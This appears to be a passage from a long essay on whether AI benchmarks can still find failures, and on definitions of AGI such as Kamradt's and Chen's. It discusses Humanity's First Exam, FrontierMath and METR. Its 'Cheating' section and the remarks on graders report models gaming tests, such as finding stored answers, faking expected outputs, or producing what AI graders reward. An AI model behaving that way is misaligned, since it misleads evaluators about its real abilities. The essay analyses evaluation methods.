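Keeping a test's questions secret makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so outsiders could not have checked most of the benchmark, and many of its errors survived for a year or longer. A critic who relies on a private test also asks readers to trust that the questions were fair, since they can't see the ones the model got wrong.

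Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them while the test is running. Both would reduce contamination. But nobody will have checked the answer to a freshly generated question by hand, so generating questions during the test works best where a program can calculate the answer, as with the Tower of Hanoi, and much less well where the answer needs an expert's judgement.

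### Human baselines for long tasks

Researchers can't claim that people pass a test until they have given it to people. This was cheap when the test was a grid puzzle that took 30 seconds, but it is expensive when the task takes days and only specialists can attempt it.

METR, a research organisation, measures models by the length of task that they complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Its test set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had to estimate the other 26. Timing three skilled people on each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours, and some people would give up or get the answer wrong. If METR's estimates were twice as long as the real times, a model that completed the tasks would appear able to handle work about twice as long as it really can.

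FrontierMath would be even harder to test on people. Its problems come from many branches of mathematics, so each would need a different group of specialists, some of whom would have to work for days. It isn't clear whom to test on Humanity's Last Exam. The average adult would get almost everything wrong, and a professor of chemistry would do little better outside chemistry. The organisers could test specialists on their own subjects, but that would compare one model with a large team of people.

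Testing the model has become more expensive too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting, which cost about $1 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost about $10. A tester who wants to show that a model can't do something has to pay for the higher setting, because a failure at the lower one may reflect only the budget.

### Cheating

A model cheats when it gets the marking program to accept something other than the work the task called for. It might find the stored answers or write a program that produces the expected output without solving the problem. Weak models rarely had the skill to do this, but cheating can be the easiest way for a capable model with a computer and many hours to work to get a high score.

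Because of cheating, METR's June 2026 estimate of the longest tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can usually complete could be anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The model would usually fail a 40-hour task if the lower figure is right, and usually succeed if the higher one is.

There is no neutral way to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have completed the task if the shortcut had not been there, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out could make the remaining tasks too easy, because a model may cheat most often on the tasks it finds hardest. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the task again, but the tester can do this only after noticing the shortcut.

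Some tests now lower a model's score for misbehaviour. In the Artificial Analysis version of AutomationBench, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, such as by changing something it should have left alone. This is reasonable if the purpose is to choose a system for an office. But the score then combines the model's ability to do the task with the care it takes, so a zero doesn't show whether the model couldn't do the task or did it carelessly.

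### Answers that graders cannot check

FrontierMath avoids disputes over marking by accepting only answers that a computer can check. A model submits a short program that must return a number or another mathematical object within 30 seconds. Mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, which this format doesn't test. A model could pass without being able to prove its answers, or fail despite being good at the kinds of mathematics that it leaves out.

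Tests of office work have the opposite problem. AA-Briefcase gives a model thousands of files from an invented business project and asks for reports, spreadsheets and presentations. No program can mark these alone, so Artificial Analysis uses other language models as judges. Under its published instructions, a judge that checks a report against a list of requirements receives only the report, not the files it cites, and must not fail it merely because a source can't be checked. A report could therefore pass that check while citing a real file for a figure that the file doesn't contain.

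The judges for these checks are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all older than the leading models they grade. Their age may not matter when they check a simple requirement, such as whether a report includes a certain total. It matters more when they compare the depth of analysis in two reports, because a weaker judge may miss what makes one better.

A model may also learn to produce what its grader rewards. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi complains that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, not a measurement, but the problem would be hard to detect from scores, since AI graders assign them.

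Test builders therefore face a trade-off. It is easier to train models on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and ARC Prize suspects that such training raised scores on its grid puzzles. Using tasks that are hard to check makes this training harder, but it also makes a failing mark less trustworthy.

### Cheap tests that still find failures

Models still fall well short of perfect scores on some tests. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index in October 2026, the best scores on its nine tests ranged from 33 percent on GDP.pdf, which has questions about long professional documents, to 78 percent on AutomationBench.

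The 33 percent score on GDP.pdf looks worse than it is, because a model must meet every marking criterion for a task to pass it. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If a model met each criterion 92 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about a third of the tasks (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34). Strict marking is an easy way to make a test that models fail. It is fair if users need every detail to be right, but most people would also fail a test marked this way.

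Tests can also be easy to build. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to models in ordinary English and asked them to write in those languages. The rules combined features that are rare in real languages or don't occur in any, and the descriptions included no sample answers. A model that only continued familiar word patterns would usually fail. Someone with an idea for an unusual grammar can build such a test without a team of mathematicians or a secret archive.

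The team tested GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, and collected 50 answers from each for every rule. The tasks were hard, and some models did much better than others. But for every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues present this as evidence that models can work from the meaning of an instruction, and they don't claim to have found a lasting weakness. They chose some of the models for their openness or simplicity, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides more current evidence. The top five models averaged only 85.8 percent on easy questions when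 they had to get every repeat and variant right.

### Hard for experts, hard for everyone

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam test expertise, although people often cite them as the main evidence that tests are running out. The argument against GPT-4 concerned tests that ordinary people pass, and ordinary people would score close to zero on FrontierMath. A model that saturates FrontierMath can do some mathematics better than nearly everyone, but it might still fail at something a ten-year-old can do. Scale Labs likewise warns that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself suggest AGI.

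There is less evidence that tests most people can pass are getting harder to build. The best models now do very well on Chollet's grid puzzles and small games, but these are only two families of tasks, and developers have had strong reasons to work on them. Success on them doesn't show how many other easy tasks a patient critic could still find. The answer keys for such tasks are also easier to check than FrontierMath's, because an ordinary person can do it in a few seconds.

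The evidence that valid tests are getting harder to build is therefore much stronger than the evidence that models no longer fail at anything. Even experts seem to be running out of short questions with a single checkable answer that stump the best models. Tests of longer tasks still produce plenty of failures, but each failure takes more effort to interpret, because someone has to check the answer key, measure what people can do, and rule out cheating.

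Even this claim rests partly on reasoning about how people build tests. Nobody appears to have audited old and new benchmarks with the same care, so the errors in FrontierMath don't prove that errors have become more common. Older tests may have had just as many errors, but fewer people looked for them.

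## When no test is left that people pass and models fail

Patient critics can probably still find easy tasks that the best models get wrong. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* in the summer of 2025 that his foundation uses two definitions of AGI. Under one, AGI is here once we "can no longer come up with problems" that humans can solve and AI can't. He called this definition observational and added that we don't have AGI while anyone can still find such a problem. Under the other definition, an AGI is a system that matches a human's learning efficiency.

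Chollet had reasoned similarly about OpenAI's o3. In remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet said he didn't think o3 was AGI and pointed out that it still failed some very easy tasks.

### A definition without a theory

The observational definition has several advantages. We can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is, or on how much weight memory should get compared with mathematics, because we only have to see whether people who look for a suitable test still find one. It is also harder to game than any single benchmark, because developers can train a model on grid puzzles but not on a test that nobody has thought of yet. And it explains why ARC Prize is not being inconsistent when it replaces its tests. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a test has served that purpose once models pass it.

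Kamradt's definition combines two claims. The first is that a system is general if nobody can find anything that people can do and it can't. This is true by any definition that takes people as the standard. The second claim, that a general intelligence must pass every test that people pass, is too strong. A system might run companies, prove theorems and learn a new card game in an evening, but always miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Under Kamradt's definition, that failure alone would mean it was not an AGI.

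The rule also counts only the abilities that people have and machines lack, and not the reverse. Even if a machine had a hundred abilities that we lack, they would not make up for its failure with the mugs.

Both halves of the definition leave open who counts as "humans". Kamradt said that the average person can do ARC Prize's tasks, but the foundation has kept tasks that only two people in ten could solve. If a problem counts whenever some specialist can solve it, an AGI would have to match every specialist. If only problems that nearly everyone can solve count, the supply of problems that models can't solve will run out much sooner.

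"AI" is ambiguous too. Shortly after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a different, unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. If a different system solves each problem, we could run out of problems that "AI" can't solve and still have no single system that is general. The definition therefore makes sense only if "AI" means one system.

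### What a fruitless search proves

The definition also depends on how good people are at inventing tests. If testers stop finding tests that people pass and the model fails, the model may have no gaps left, or they may have run out of ideas.

Suppose that a model does have a real gap, and that each attempt to write a test has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If the attempts are independent, twenty in a row will find nothing with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Sixty in a row will find nothing about 5 percent of the time. What we should conclude depends on how likely we thought a gap was before the search:

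| Fruitless attempts | Chance of this if there is a gap | Probability of a gap if we began at 50% | Probability of a gap if we began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 26% | 76% |
| 60 | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5% |

The 5 percent is made up, and a narrower gap would be harder to find. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of finding it, sixty attempts would find nothing 55 percent of the time, and it would take about 300 to reduce that to 5 percent.

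Real attempts aren't independent, so a fruitless search is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Test designers read the same papers and copy each other's formats. All three ARC-AGI tests, the first by Chollet and the other two by his foundation, use coloured cells on a grid. If there is an even chance that the gap lies in a kind of task no designer thinks to try, sixty attempts will find nothing about 52 percent of the time. More attempts of the same kind can't bring that below 50 percent.

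Developers make the problem worse by fixing the failures that testers find. Once a failure becomes well known, they often train the next model on similar tasks, so the gaps people have already found tend to close first. This can make a model look more general than it is, even if nobody intended it to.

It would help if a wider range of people searched for such tests. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, through Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. Strangers with different jobs and hobbies are likely to be more independent of one another than a few research teams. But the contest lasts only three weeks, and the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise, not cash, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*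 (2026). If entrants found very few such questions, that would be only modest evidence that few exist.

### Humanity's First Exam

The contest accompanies Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The exam is the most careful recent search for easy questions that models fail. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

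Kelly and colleagues collected mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit, grouped them under 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

This last requirement is weaker than it sounds. Five models with four attempts each give 20 answers. If every model had a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, at least one of the 20 answers would still be wrong about 46 percent of the time. Some questions may therefore have qualified because of a single wrong answer.

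The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. About three fifths of the questions include a picture. The team had planned a category for analogies, one of the abilities French thought central to general intelligence, but the finished exam has no analogy questions.

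Kelly and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts. The generous measure, pass@4, gives credit if at least one of four attempts is right. The strict one, written pass⁴, gives credit only if all four are right. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, it scores

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and pass⁴ = p⁴

A model with p = 0.9 would score 99.99 percent on the first measure and 66 percent on the second. The exam's main score is stricter still, because a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The same model would do this about 19 percent of the time.

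The top five models all scored 100 percent on the generous measure for families and between 80.5 and 92.4 percent on the strict one. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and that the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent. The models could not search the web or run code.

Astra's errors must cluster in a small number of question families. It answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. If its errors were independent and spread evenly over the exam, it would have a perfect record on only about 70 percent of the 16-question families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), but it had one on 92.4 percent. This looks more like a real difficulty with certain questions than random error.

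Across the 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Rojas reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent.

These results don't show that people pass the exam and models fail it. Faisal reports that four people tried each original question, that the team kept a question only if at least three of them got it right, and that people averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8 percent, even though the team had removed questions that people found hard and favoured questions that models had got wrong. The comparison is rough, since Astra's figure also covers the variations. But if the 90.8 percent refers to the questions in the final exam, about 37 percent of the original questions were ones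 that one of the four people got wrong.

The human figure of 90.8 percent isn't comparable with Astra's 92.4, because the human figure is for getting one answer right and Astra's is for getting all 16 right. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since someone who reads one neon sign carefully will probably read the next one carefully too. Measuring it would require a study in which people answer whole families several times.

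The exam is good evidence that most leading models are less reliable than their best answers suggest, which matters to anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised. But it is weak evidence that the best model, Astra, lacks general intelligence, because Astra could do every kind of task in the exam and most of its trouble was with seeing.

Other weaknesses are harder to turn into a test. thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. People can usually work this out with a colleague, at least after a question or two. But the right answer depends on what a particular person meant, so it would be difficult to write a test with an answer key. We could therefore run out of tests that people pass and models fail, and still notice something that people do better. Kamradt's definition doesn't allow for this possibility.

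### Tests that nobody has run

We can't say that no test is left while many proposed tests remain untried. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, published a table that sets GPT-6 Astra's results beside tests that researchers have proposed. The Society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. The table's only evidence on Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models.

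The same is true of the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. This test made more sense when people wrote programs by hand. The designers of a language model can't explain in detail how it produces even an ordinary paragraph, so a model could pass without being especially creative.

Several of the proposed tests require the machine to have a body. In the coffee test, credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to take university classes alongside people and earn a degree. A language model without a robot can't begin the coffee test, but that is no evidence of whether it understands kitchens.

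A tester could separate a lack of hands from problems with memory or planning by giving the model a helper with a camera who follows its instructions exactly. If they make the coffee, the model was missing only hands. If it keeps sending the helper to the same empty cupboard, we have learned something about its memory or planning. Whether a fully general machine should also control its own hands depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, but the wording "problems that humans can do" seems to include them.

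The table also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus chose with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are professional work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases, or turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three require books worthy of a Pulitzer, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

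A system that did the other seven tasks but none of those three would miss the pass mark by one, so to pass, a system must do at least one thing that almost nobody can do. This is a much harsher condition for AGI than passing the tests that ordinary people pass. The test works better as Marcus and Brundage intended, with success as evidence of generality, because the tasks differ so much that a narrow system could hardly do eight.

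Astra's results are relevant to two of the ten tasks. It learned ARC Prize's games, but these are much simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI says it also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but this doesn't show that it could formalise every proof in the literature. Neither result settles whether Astra could do the corresponding task.

### Inferring intelligence from many results

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego think it is a mistake to wait until models pass every test that people pass. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that *Nature* published in February, they argue that language models already have general intelligence. They start from the common idea of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they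 deny that any sharp line separates systems that have it from those that don't. When we judge other people, they write, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous).

Johnson, writing for the university, says Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

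On this approach, the mugs would count only slightly against a system. Chen and colleagues don't treat one missing ability as decisive, because no person can do every cognitive task, and people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. Their view is more convincing than Kamradt's, since under his rule one odd weakness outweighs everything else a system can do.

Chen and colleagues' case also has weak points. As with Deep Blue's chess, an expert result is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than it would be of a person's. They also remark that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But we already know a great deal about people, and anyone who knows less about a machine needs more evidence before crediting it with general intelligence.

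The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a version of this objection in the comments on the Daily Nous post. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. He argues that how a system came to produce its answers is similarly relevant to whether they show intelligence. This is convincing for a system trained on a huge amount of human writing, possibly including the test.

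Maudlin goes further and says that behaviour alone could never be enough to show intelligence, because a large enough lookup table could give all the right answers without any. Such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, but he replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can do well without being so large. Here he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show. His objection also matters less if general intelligence means the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, since a system could have that ability however it works inside.

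Another commenter, Daniel Story, found it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could answer that requiring "almost all" cognitive tasks allows exceptions, and that moving a hand isn't mainly a cognitive task. They also give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner objected that Hawking still had a body and pursued his own goals, whereas language models mostly wait for someone to give them a task. He thinks a general intelligence may need to form new goals when its situation changes.

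Learning is a more serious difficulty. Chen and colleagues dismiss the complaint that models need far more data than children. They compare two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. But if both had to take up an unfamiliar game, we would expect the fast learner to do better. General intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, so slow learning is evidence against it. Models that need a lot of training data aren't necessarily slow to learn once trained, however, and Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that at least one current model isn't always slow.

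### The claims of September 2026

Company leaders made the same claim in September with much less argument. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman said at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". He later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both lead companies that profit from excitement about AI.

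Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, questioned the figures behind the launch. OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then changed it back. A draft for journalists had also given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, not 99.9. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different settings to get the highest score.

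ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3 results for six reasoning settings with the Provider Adapter, ranging from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. The highest setting scored 98.6 percent and a lower one scored 99.9 percent, so choosing the best setting added only about one point, while the choice of harness made a far larger difference.

Astra's results on other tests are a better reason to doubt that it crossed a threshold. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of many tasks, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked below Sol on workplace tasks. If Astra's great improvement on unfamiliar games had come from a large gain in general ability, we would expect to see some of that gain elsewhere, though an index can miss real improvements.

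None of this shows that Brockman and Huang were wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that AGI had arrived by 2023, and Astra would easily qualify by their standard. OpenAI's Charter requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the published results don't show that Astra does. Nobody can check Brockman and Huang's claims until they say which definition they mean.

### Moving the goalposts

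Defenders of the models often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. A critic says machines can't do a task, a machine does it, and the critic then says the task never required intelligence. Critics answer that the old tests were poor and that they learned this when a machine passed them.

A critic can consistently take failures seriously and give little weight to a single pass. Suppose that a general system would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a system that isn't general would pass it half the time, perhaps by using a shortcut. A failure is then ten times more likely from a system that isn't general (0.5/0.05), while a pass is only 1.9 times more likely from one that is (0.95/0.5). Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that a system is general should be about 91 percent sure that it isn't after a failure, but only about 66 percent sure that it is after a pass.

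But if a system passes five independent tests of this kind, the odds that it is general rise to about 25 to 1. A critic who dismisses each pass separately, returning to the original doubt every time, ignores most of that evidence. The passes may not be independent, since a developer can train a model for all five tests, but then the critic should explain what the passes have in common.

It also matters when the critic raised the objection. French criticised the Turing test in 1990, decades before a language model passed it. Chollet warned in 2019 that training could produce skill without intelligence, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. None of them invented the objection after a model had passed. French did accept that passing the Turing test would prove intelligence, but he had in mind an interrogator who asked searching questions rather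 than one who made small talk for five minutes.

Kamradt's definition requires people to keep writing new tests, so writing one each time a model passes isn't cheating. It would be cheating if ordinary people could no longer pass the new tests, which could happen if ARC Prize turns to recursive self-improvement.

People who announce AGI can also avoid being wrong by never saying what would count against their claim. Marcus and Brundage fixed their tasks, pass mark and deadline in advance. But their list is too demanding, because by the end of 2027 a system could do everything that ordinary people can do and still fail it.
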